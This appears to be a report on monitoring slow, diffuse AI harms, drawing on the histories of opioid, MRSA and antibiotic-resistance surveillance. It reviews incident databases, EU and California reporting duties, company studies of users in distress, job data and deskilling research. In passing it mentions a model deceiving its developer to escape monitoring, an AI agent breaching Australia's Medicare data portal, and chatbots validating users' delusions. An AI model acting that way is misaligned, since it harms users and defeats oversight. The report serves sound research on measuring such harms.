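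The correction for missing drug names had a more measurable effect. In 2017 the White House Council of Economic Advisers used Ruhm's work to raise the estimate of opioid deaths in 2015 by 24%, from 33,091 to about 41,000. It put the cost of the crisis at $504 billion, several times earlier estimates. Most of that increase came from placing a money value on each life lost, not from the corrected count. The president had declared the emergency the month before, so the new estimate can't have caused that decision.

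### Promises on resistance before and after 2022

Governments recognised antibiotic resistance as a global threat before researchers had a good estimate of the deaths it caused. This recognition led to measurement, the reverse of the usual account. WHO made better surveillance one of the five objectives of its 2015 action plan and set up GLASS to meet it.

In September 2016 the UN General Assembly held a high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance and agreed a political declaration that promised national plans and better coordination but set no target for reducing deaths. Leaders already had rough numbers. That April, Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had used the forecast of 10 million deaths a year to argue that resistance could become a greater threat than cancer. The forecast was weak but politically useful, and it came from a review that the British government had commissioned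 because it was already worried about resistance.

In the UN declaration of September 2024, governments agreed to aim for a 10% reduction by 2030 in deaths *associated* with bacterial resistance, against a 2019 baseline of 4.95 million. That baseline is the newer estimate, from the GRAM study, so the declaration proves that a measurement shaped a commitment. But leaders had held a similar meeting eight years earlier, so it does not show that the estimate made them take resistance seriously.

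The target counts deaths "associated" with resistance, and a 10% cut would mean 495,000 fewer a year. Vaccines, clean water and better hospital hygiene could all help to achieve this by preventing infections, even if the remaining bacteria were just as resistant. This wording allows more ways to meet the target, but it also means a government could report progress on resistance when resistance itself had not changed.

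Checking the target will be difficult. The GRAM researchers later estimated 4.71 million associated deaths for 2021, which is 240,000 below the baseline and almost half of the promised reduction, three years before the promise was made. Some of the difference may come from changes to the model or from the pandemic. A fair test would have to estimate deaths in both 2019 and 2030 with the same method and data of similar quality.

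The declaration also called for an independent panel on evidence, which WHO and three partner organisations were to establish in 2025. The panel could help by setting the method for that comparison before anyone knows whether the target has been met. Money has been harder to secure. The declaration sought $100 million to help countries fund their plans, but within a year Britain had announced the end of the Fleming Fund, which supported the surveillance needed to check progress.

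### England's MRSA target

England offers a clearer case of a count tied to action. Voluntary laboratory reports had shown MRSA's share of *S. aureus* bloodstream infections rising from about 2% in the early 1990s to about 40% by 2000. In April 2001 the government began requiring hospital trusts to report these infections, and it published each trust's results. In November 2004 it set a target to halve MRSA bloodstream infections by 2008.

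| Year (April to March) | MRSA bloodstream infections | Change from 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 7,291 | |
| 2003–04 | 7,700 | |
| 2005–06 | 7,096 | −8% |
| 2007–08 | 4,451 | −42% |
| 2008–09 | 2,935 | −62% |
| 2010–11 | 1,481 | −81% |

Compulsory counting alone brought no large fall in its first five years. Numbers dropped steeply only after the government added the target, a hand-washing campaign, visits by improvement teams and, in 2006, a legal code on hospital infections. Counting still contributed directly, because the target depended on it and it let managers see which hospitals were failing.

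The fall in MRSA is unlikely to be due to hospitals under pressure taking fewer blood samples. The same blood test detects ordinary *S. aureus*, which the usual drugs can treat, so less testing should have reduced both. Stone and colleagues, who evaluated the hand-washing campaign in 2012, found that the MRSA rate fell from 1.88 to 0.91 per 10,000 bed-days over four years, while the rate for ordinary *S. aureus* fell much less, from 2.67 to 2.23. They linked the fall in MRSA to greater use of alcohol hand rub, visits by the health department's improvement teams and the 2006 law.

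The same comparison raises a question about the campaign's effect, because cleaner hands should also have prevented more of the ordinary infections. Measures aimed specifically at MRSA, such as screening and isolating patients who carried it, may explain the difference. The dominant strains may also have been dying out. Wyllie and colleagues reported in 2011 that MRSA in Oxfordshire hospitals had begun to fall before infection control intensified, and that the fall varied by strain. The national policy probably prevented many infections, but it cannot be credited with the whole 81% fall.

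### How the three claims fare

Governments can act on a harm before it is well counted. The FDA and Congress responded to OxyContin without reliable national figures, and governments adopted a plan on antimicrobial resistance before good global estimates existed. But officials in both cases had at least a crude number, such as the DEA's 117 deaths or the forecast of 10 million, so people may still need some count before they accept a harm as *large*.

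Counts alone are not enough to bring about recognition and action. CDC's epidemiologists published the rise in opioid deaths and took it to Congress, but three years later official statisticians still described a lack of recognition. England counted MRSA infections for years before they fell.

The evidence is strongest that counts help target responses. They distinguished deaths linked to methadone prescriptions from those linked to addiction clinics, and showed which English hospitals were failing. They can also misdirect responses, as when the CDC's old definition counted illegal fentanyl as a prescription drug. It is less certain whether counts speed up recognition, because none of these histories includes a similar harm that went uncounted. Kerlikowske's account suggests that a count can do so once somebody shows it to the right person, using a comparison that person already understands.

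## What present AI monitoring records and misses

No country keeps a register of AI harms comparable to the American file of death certificates. Anyone looking for slow damage from AI has to rely on news reports of incidents, companies' notices to regulators, companies' studies of their own users, and employment statistics. Most of the news reports and notices start from a specific event, and a diffuse harm may never produce one.

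### Collections built from the news

The AI Incident Database has been public since 2020 and held more than 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed its contents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article. An editor checks whether the event already has an entry and, if so, adds the source to that entry, so ten articles about one crash count as one incident.

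*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five tests a submission must pass to become a new incident. There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, editors ask whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI.

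If a thousand pupils each learned slightly less mathematics because chatbots did their homework, no editor could say which pupil was harmed or on what day. Under the guide, a study that showed the loss by comparing test scores would be an "issue" and would not add to the number of incidents. Case and Deaton's work on midlife deaths would not have counted as an incident either, because it compared death rates and described no individual case.

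The database's editors know about this limit. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called their own definition of an incident "eventy" in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. Two years after the database launched, reports of risks without an event had piled up in the review queue.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated collection with a wider definition. Its incidents can include a "series of events" that leads to harm indirectly, which could cover a slow-burn harm. But the OECD finds incidents only through the news, by a process that *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes:

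1. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening. The monitor takes the groups that mention AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. Two OpenAI language models, a small one and then a larger one, read a summary of each group. They sort it as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (possible harm) or unrelated.
3. The models then classify the articles one by one, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
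4. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar ones in the collection and merges any that match.

The software adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. This works well enough for a sudden event such as a car crash, but a harm that newspapers return to every few months could be recorded as several incidents. Harms that newspapers never cover would not be recorded. The number of incidents and hazards recorded is also uncertain, because the methodology gives a daily average of about 10 in one passage and 30 in another.

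A rising count in either collection may reflect more harm or more press interest:

entries = harmful events × share that reach the news × share that editors or software accept

If 10,000 harmful events happen each year and reporters cover 1% of them, a collection that accepts every report gains 100 entries. After a famous lawsuit, reporters might cover 3%, and the count would triple with no change in harm. The count could also fall while harm grew, if reporters lost interest in a common type of incident, such as lawyers filing invented citations. Changes in how a collection sorts reports can also affect the count. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older sorting software with language models, and it has been reclassifying earlier entries to match. Until it finishes, the series may contain a break like the one a new edition of the ICD causes in death statistics.

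*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* looks at shares of coverage instead of totals. It divides the OECD's reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining attention relative to others. Using shares removes the effect of a general rise in coverage, but a theme's share can fall even when its count stays the same. For example, if privacy stories stay at 20 a month while all stories rise from 100 to 200, privacy drops from 20% of coverage to 10%.

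Neither collection has a denominator, such as the number of people using AI. This is a bigger problem than delay, since the OECD processes events within four days, while an overdose can take months to reach the national count. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as comparative safety rates without a denominator. They also expect the database to underrepresent harms "unfolding as ordinary administration". An example would be a benefits office whose software wrongly rejects slightly more claims each year.

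### What companies must report

Companies can know about harms that no journalist hears of, so a legal duty to report could fill part of the gap. But lawmakers have had no standard case definition to use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counted as an AI "incident". The main European and Californian reporting duties differ considerably.

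| Duty | What the company reports | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents with a likely link to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | In application since August 2025 |
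| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals | Once a year | First reports due from July 2027 |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several harms, including death, serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance). The word "indirectly" leaves some room for gradual harm.

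Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a company to report an incident once it has established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If hiring software lowered disabled applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 8%, no rejected applicant could know whether the software made the difference. Someone would have to compare thousands of applications before the company had anything to report. The Act also requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after sale, which might reveal such a gap, but the Commission has until September 2027 to issue guidance on their monitoring plans.

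The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 still seems to apply from its original date of 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending act that postponed most rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. When legislators reached the provisional deal, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties facing delay, but the final text postpones three sections of the AI Act, and Article 73 is in none of them.

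But those three sections determine which systems count as high-risk. The amending act also generally exempts systems on the market before the new dates, unless their designs later change significantly. Article 73 therefore probably binds almost nobody yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in July 2026 that the Commission had not published its final guidance on the article.

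The reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, already applies. It covers harm to mental health, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so a person whose delusions deepened over months of conversation might qualify as a case. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that companies that sign the EU's code of practice must also look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases. They must describe the chain of events and the model's part in it, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This duty comes closer than the other event-based duties to covering gradual harm, at least to an individual, but it gives the regulator separate cases and no rate of harm among users.

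California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is aimed at disasters and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. One kind of critical safety incident is catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". If AI agents cheated a million people out of $2,000 each in separate frauds, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. One death or injury counts as a critical safety incident only if it results from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to the model's internal parameters. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, even if nobody is injured, if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

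The individual reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will learn little from them. Even the versions sent to state legislators may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is unclear what consequences the companies' reports will have.

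SB 243, California's *Companion chatbots* law (California Legislature, 2025), is the only one of these laws that requires a regular count. Operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and report how many referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The state will publish the data. An April summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still gives 1 July 2027 as the starting date for reporting. A referral made in January 2026 will therefore be reported about 18 months later.

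The referral count will be hard to interpret because the law allows operators to report only the listed items, which don't include the number of users. If a company's referrals rise from 10,000 to 20,000, it may have twice as many users, or the same users may be in greater distress. The company may also have begun to detect signs it used to miss, in which case better detection will make its product look more dangerous. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't prescribe one, so figures from different companies may not be comparable.

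Governments can be slow to learn of even a sudden event. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported that November in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach". This delay can be measured because the breach had a date, which a slow-burn harm may lack. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because a breach without death, injury or catastrophic damage is reportable only if the model deceived its developer.

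### What companies learn from their own users

Chatbot companies have detailed exposure data, which most public-health researchers lack. They know how often each account uses the product and what the user writes. They have published some of their findings.

OpenAI's October 2025 post "Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations" estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. The last column applies the post's percentages to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported that month.

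| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The case definition differs between columns. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the results considerably.

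For example, suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. If a classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, it flags 630 true cases and about 500 false ones, or 0.11% of users. If the false alarm rate rises to 0.1%, it flags 0.16% of users, so the apparent rate rises by 44% although the users are the same.

A weekly figure also isn't enough to work out a yearly total. The same 1.2 million people might show suicidal intent every week, but if the group largely changes from week to week, the yearly total would be far higher. Nor is it possible to tell from these figures whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, since some users were surely ill before they used it and some may have found help there. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to follow similar people who used it different amounts.

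Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studied something closer to a diffuse AI harm. In "Who's in Charge?", published in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A Claude model rated each for "disempowerment potential", from none to severe. The researchers looked for conversations that might lead users to form distorted beliefs about reality, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's unfounded belief that others were persecuting them, or write a message to a partner that the user sent unchanged.

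Roughly one conversation in 1,300 showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for distorted value judgments, and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. In a sample of 1.5 million, that is about 1,150, 710 and 250 conversations. Milder forms appeared in about one conversation in 50 to 70.

These are rates of potential harm. To protect privacy, the researchers relied on the model to read the conversations, and a conversation seldom shows what the user did next. The data therefore resemble laboratory isolates with no record of whether the patient survived. The study also covers only one company's consumer product. Its rates per conversation cannot be compared with OpenAI's rates per weekly user, since one user may have dozens of conversations in a week.

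The researchers also found that disempowerment potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from conversations on which users chose to leave feedback, and those users may be unusual or may have changed over the year. A rise in personal conversations could also have produced the trend. More troublingly, users tended to rate conversations with greater disempowerment potential more favourably. If that holds generally, a company that relied on complaints or satisfaction scores would miss this kind of harm and might train its models to cause more of it.

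Outsiders can examine the definitions and reasoning in both publications, but they can't sample the private conversations themselves or check the classifiers' labels against them. They could apply similar definitions to conversations that volunteers donate, though these volunteers may differ from the people most at risk. The company also decides what to measure and whether to publish it again, so a continuous series isn't guaranteed.

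### White-collar jobs and AI

Employment statistics have a known population, fairly stable definitions and decades of earlier figures, which the other sources lack. This suits them well to tracking slow changes, but they seldom include whether an employer used AI, and for what.

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios's "1m+ missing jobs" reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Burning Glass and RAISE US attributed the gap to hires that employers never made, not to layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

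The 1.5 million is the expected number of jobs minus the actual number, so, like any excess estimate, it depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical sector that starts with 50 million jobs, lowering the assumed growth rate from 1% to 0.7% a year would reduce the estimated shortfall after seven years by 1.1 million jobs.

Even with a perfect baseline, the gap would include the effects of everything that changed after the pandemic. Technology companies had hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and interest rates then rose sharply. Remote work may have made it easier to move office jobs abroad. The period of decline also starts in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few businesses could have reorganised their work around it. AI may explain more of the later losses, but a single total combines them with the earlier ones.

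This kind of harm is also difficult to trace through individual cases. A worker who loses a job knows it and may claim unemployment benefit, but a graduate who is not hired cannot tell which vacancy would have existed without AI, and the employer has no dismissal to record.

"Canaries in the Coal Mine?", published in August 2025 by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then tracked employment by age. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, employment fell by 13% relative to the least exposed after generative AI came into wide use. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

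The researchers controlled for changes that affect a whole company. Suppose the number of young programmers at a firm falls from 100 to 80, while the number of young staff in less exposed jobs falls from 100 to 90. Weak sales might explain the shared drop, which leaves a relative decline of about 11% among the programmers (80 ÷ 90 = 0.89). This is better evidence than a national gap, but it can't rule out a cause that affected programmers more than their colleagues, such as a correction after years of overhiring in software. The researchers also measured what AI could do in each occupation, not whether a particular employer used it.

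Critics have pointed to the lack of disruption elsewhere. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University compared the mix of American occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, and the change had begun before the release. This is a fair objection to claims about the whole labour market, but it is less damaging to the Stanford result. Workers in their early twenties in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so a fall in their employment would barely change the national mix. Life expectancy figures did not show rising deaths among middle-aged white Americans for much the same reason.

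Better data on which employers use AI would help settle the matter. About a quarter of businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau's regular surveys, as Fortune reported in December 2026 in "Goldman crunches the layoff math". In computing and publishing, the share was above 60%. Workers' own answers suggest wider use. A Gallup report from November 2026, "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work", found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, though only 16% used it daily.

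These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the Census Bureau counts businesses and Gallup counts people. If 90 firms have 10 workers each, 10 firms have 500 each, and only the large firms use AI, then 10% of businesses use it but 85% of workers have an employer that does. Neither figure alone shows whether the employers that adopted AI are the ones that stopped hiring.

For their 2025 paper, "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects", Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations in Denmark about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. This is strong evidence against early, widespread harm to people already in these jobs. However, the data end in 2024, and a survey of workers is poorly suited to finding people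 who were never hired.

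## What monitoring would reveal diffuse AI harms

Danish data link workers' chatbot use to their pay records, but Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* that no nationally representative survey links people's use of AI to their health. They compare research that uses only chatbot companies' data to a study of smoking that includes only people who buy cigarettes.

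### Seven requirements

Parikh and colleagues want epidemiologists to study AI much as they study air pollution. The requirements for doing so listed below are inferred from the histories of overdoses, midlife deaths and resistant infections, and are not an established standard.

| Requirement | Evidence from the health cases |
|---|---|
| A case definition | CDC's old definition of a prescription opioid death included illegal fentanyl and misdirected officials |
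| Exposure data | Death records contain no full history of smoking, jobs or prescriptions, so researchers still disagree about why midlife deaths rose |
| An outcome series that starts before the harm grows | Case and Deaton could date the midlife reversal because they had twenty earlier years of death rates |
| A way to link exposure and outcome | Baltas and colleagues found deaths from resistance by comparing laboratory results with patients' records |
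| Detail by subgroup | Life expectancy figures concealed rising deaths among middle-aged white Americans |
| A known reporting lag | NCHS can adjust recent overdose counts because it has measured how late the records arrive |
| Analysts independent of those who supply the data | Gelman and Auerbach corrected the midlife figures within weeks, using the same public records |

Exposure is harder to define for AI than for cigarettes. A company can change its chatbot overnight for millions of people, so the data need to include the version as well as the hours of use. They should also include the purpose, since an hour of debugging code is unlikely to affect someone in the same way as an hour of confiding in a chatbot. Parikh and colleagues would also record which tools a person has access to and how much they depend on them. They accept surveys as a starting point but want to check the answers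 against phone logs, because people misjudge their own use.

### Measures for three harms

The next table applies these requirements to three possible harms. The choice of measures is again an inference.

| Harm | Outcome | Exposure | Missing link | Earliest plausible signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening mental health among heavy chatbot users | New depression, psychosis, self-harm and suicide | Hours, purpose and chatbot version | Usage logs matched to health records | More new symptoms among heavy users in repeated surveys |
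| Loss of entry-level work | New hires aged 22–25, by employer and occupation | When each employer adopted AI, and for which tasks | Adoption records matched to payrolls | Fewer junior hires at adopting employers than at similar ones without AI |
| Loss of skill or judgement | Results on the same task without AI | Share of each person's work that involves AI | Records of AI use matched to individual performance | Worse unassisted results while assisted results hold up |

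A Danish study shows that clinical notes can reveal possible mental health harms from chatbots even when nobody has systematically recorded chatbot use. Researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" (Fortune, 2026). Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. That is 0.07% of the patients, but the search would miss cases where the patient didn't mention a chatbot and the clinician didn't ask.

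The number of such notes rose over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Healthcare in Europe that part of the increase probably came from greater awareness among staff. Kentucky's gabapentin figures jumped for a similar reason when the state began routine testing. Asking every patient a standard question, starting on a known date, would remove much of this problem. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, found no validated screening questions on whether patients had used AI before seeking care. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, suggests asking patients which chatbots they use, how often and for what.

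Individual accounts can help researchers write a case definition, but they cannot provide a rate. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines 185 reports that people sent to a support group's website. Raters found descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Everyone in the sample already thought a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, describes compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as changes that may come before a crisis. Researchers could survey people about all three before anyone needed hospital care.

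For entry-level work, hiring should change before employment does. Suppose a firm has 100 junior staff, and each year 25 leave and 25 are hired. If it cuts hiring to 15, new hires fall by 40% at once, but the number of junior staff falls by only 10% in the first year. Statistical agencies could ask employers when they began using AI for each kind of work, then match the answers to payroll records. The matched records would show whether each employer had adopted AI, which the Stanford payroll study did not measure.

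### What studies of skill loss have found

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where hospitals already measure how well doctors perform. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. Doctors then used the software in only some examinations, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to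 10.5).

Patients were not randomly assigned to the before and after groups, and critics have suggested other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, observed in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months. However, the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate slightly.

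*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that two other measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20% that nearly matches the fall in the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance for that measure. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level, which suggests that any additional misses were mainly less dangerous growths.

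A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
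|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never came to rely on software that didn't improve their results. But a sizeable loss is still possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland.

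Randomised experiments provide stronger evidence of causation but cover a much shorter time. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems and others no help. They then removed the assistant and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these, and the other group solved 74%.

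Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with AI could easily pass that test. They lost 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the other, so the AI group probably kept more people who were poor at fractions. In a second experiment, they screened 667 people before giving anyone AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. People who had asked the AI for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, though participants chose how to use the AI.

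These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and may have measured missed practice more than lost skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at debugging it. This study also concerned skills that people were still acquiring. To detect a slow decline among experienced workers, an employer could have them do a small random share of their tasks without AI each month. In medicine, the patients affected would miss any benefit from the software.

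### Forty-five extra deaths

A hypothetical example shows why linked data matter so much. A country has 49,000 suicides a year and one million heavy chatbot users. Based on these users' ages and sexes, statisticians would expect 150 of them to die by suicide in a year. If their risk is 30% higher, 195 die, 45 more than expected.

The table compares those extra deaths with ordinary chance variation, taken as the square root of the expected number.

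| Data | Expected deaths | Extra deaths | Chance variation | Extra deaths ÷ chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National total | 49,000 | 45 | 221 | 0.2 |
| Linked records of all heavy users | 150 | 45 | 12.2 | 3.7 |
| Linked records of a tenth of heavy users | 15 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Linked records of a million people, half of them wrongly classed as heavy users | 150 | 22.5 | 12.2 | 1.8 |

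The extra deaths are 0.1% of the national total and would be impossible to see there. Even with twenty times as many heavy users, the 900 extra deaths would be less than 2% of the total, and many other changes could move the total by that much. In the linked records of all heavy users, the excess is about 3.7 standard deviations. The yearly count would vary around 195, but in about nine years out of ten it would be above 174, the top of the range that chance alone would usually produce.

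The last two rows show why a partial link may fail. With a tenth of the users, the same 30% increase could easily be due to chance. Poor exposure data also make the increase harder to detect, because light users in the study dilute it.

People in distress may use chatbots more, so none of this proves that chatbots caused the deaths. Suppose that in an ordinary million people of these ages and sexes, 50,000 are in severe distress and account for 60 of the 150 suicides. The other 950,000 account for 90. If 90,000 of the million heavy users were in severe distress before they began using chatbots, they would account for 108 deaths and the remaining 910,000 for 86. The total would be 194, almost exactly the number in the example, even if chatbots had no effect.

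Researchers could allow for this if they knew how distressed each person was before heavy use began. Later measurements are less suitable, because adjusting for distress that a chatbot had caused would hide part of the harm. If people with strong family support were more likely to become heavy users, their lower risk could bias the results in the opposite direction and hide a real effect.

### Designs that help to identify a cause

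Surveys that follow the same people over time can establish whether heavy chatbot use or distress came first. Parikh and colleagues outline one for adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis of depression. Researchers would track their chatbot use for 12 months through self-reports and phone logs, and identify new depressive episodes by a cutoff score on a standard questionnaire or a clinical diagnosis. They would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and peer relationships.

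If 10% of other adolescents became depressed in a year and 13% of heavy users did, such a study would need only about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would need more to allow for dropouts and for other differences between the groups. In a survey of 10,000 heavy users, they would expect only one or two suicides a year, so they would need linked official records to study the rarest outcomes.

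Even an experiment on AI harms needs a comparison group that does not use the AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot. By the end, participants felt slightly less lonely but socialised less with other people. Every group had a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether chatbots or something else, such as holidays, had caused these changes.

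A company can create a comparison by introducing a product in different places at different times. Suppose hospital admissions for self-harm are 100 per 100,000 people in two regions. Over the next year they rise to 112 in the region with the product and 105 in the region that does not yet have it. The product may account for 7 of the 12 extra admissions per 100,000, provided that the two regions would otherwise have changed alike. Because the company chose the launch dates, this difference cannot be the result of distressed people choosing to use the product more.

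Companies stagger their launches too briefly for comparisons between countries to reveal a harm that takes a year to develop. OpenAI began to introduce ChatGPT for Teens, a more restricted version, on 18 August 2026 and scheduled Australia last, only three weeks later, on 8 September, according to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026). The product's age limit might offer another comparison. The software moves users it estimates to be under 18 into the restricted version, so researchers could compare people just below and just above that age. They would have to allow for everything else that changes at 18, such as leaving school.

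Researchers can study changes to a chatbot's features in a similar way. If a company strengthens its safety filters in March, they can compare the trend in users' symptoms before and after the change, and check whether users of a rival chatbot show the same pattern. This requires a public record of what changed and when. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends that states require companies to document changes to their models. The comparison would still be difficult if the company altered several features at once, or if news coverage of the change led more people to seek help.

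Investigators of sudden deaths could also ask about chatbot use, as they already ask about drugs. This suggestion is an inference from the overdose records. Suppose they found heavy use in 30% of suicides. If 30% of similar living people were also heavy users, the figure would be no cause for concern. If only 20% were, the odds of heavy use would be 1.7 times as high among those who died. Investigators would therefore need to ask in every case, and a survey would need to ask living people the same question. Relatives may not know the answer, and investigators may be unable to unlock the person's phone.

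The most powerful design combines usage records with health records without giving anyone both sets of names. A company and a health registry could each turn a person's identifying details into the same secret code. A public statistics office would match the codes and give researchers weekly hours of use, product versions and diagnoses, but no names or messages. The office would release only totals above a minimum size. Morrin proposes similar protections for a system in which clinicians report suspected cases and patients can donate their transcripts, and writes that this would move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes".

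### When almost everyone is exposed

All these comparisons become weaker as AI spreads. Suppose people outside the heavy-user group also use chatbots a little, and this raises their risk by 10%. Researchers using them as the baseline would expect 165 deaths among the million heavy users instead of 150. They would find 30 extra deaths instead of 45, and the result would fall from 3.7 to 2.3 standard deviations.

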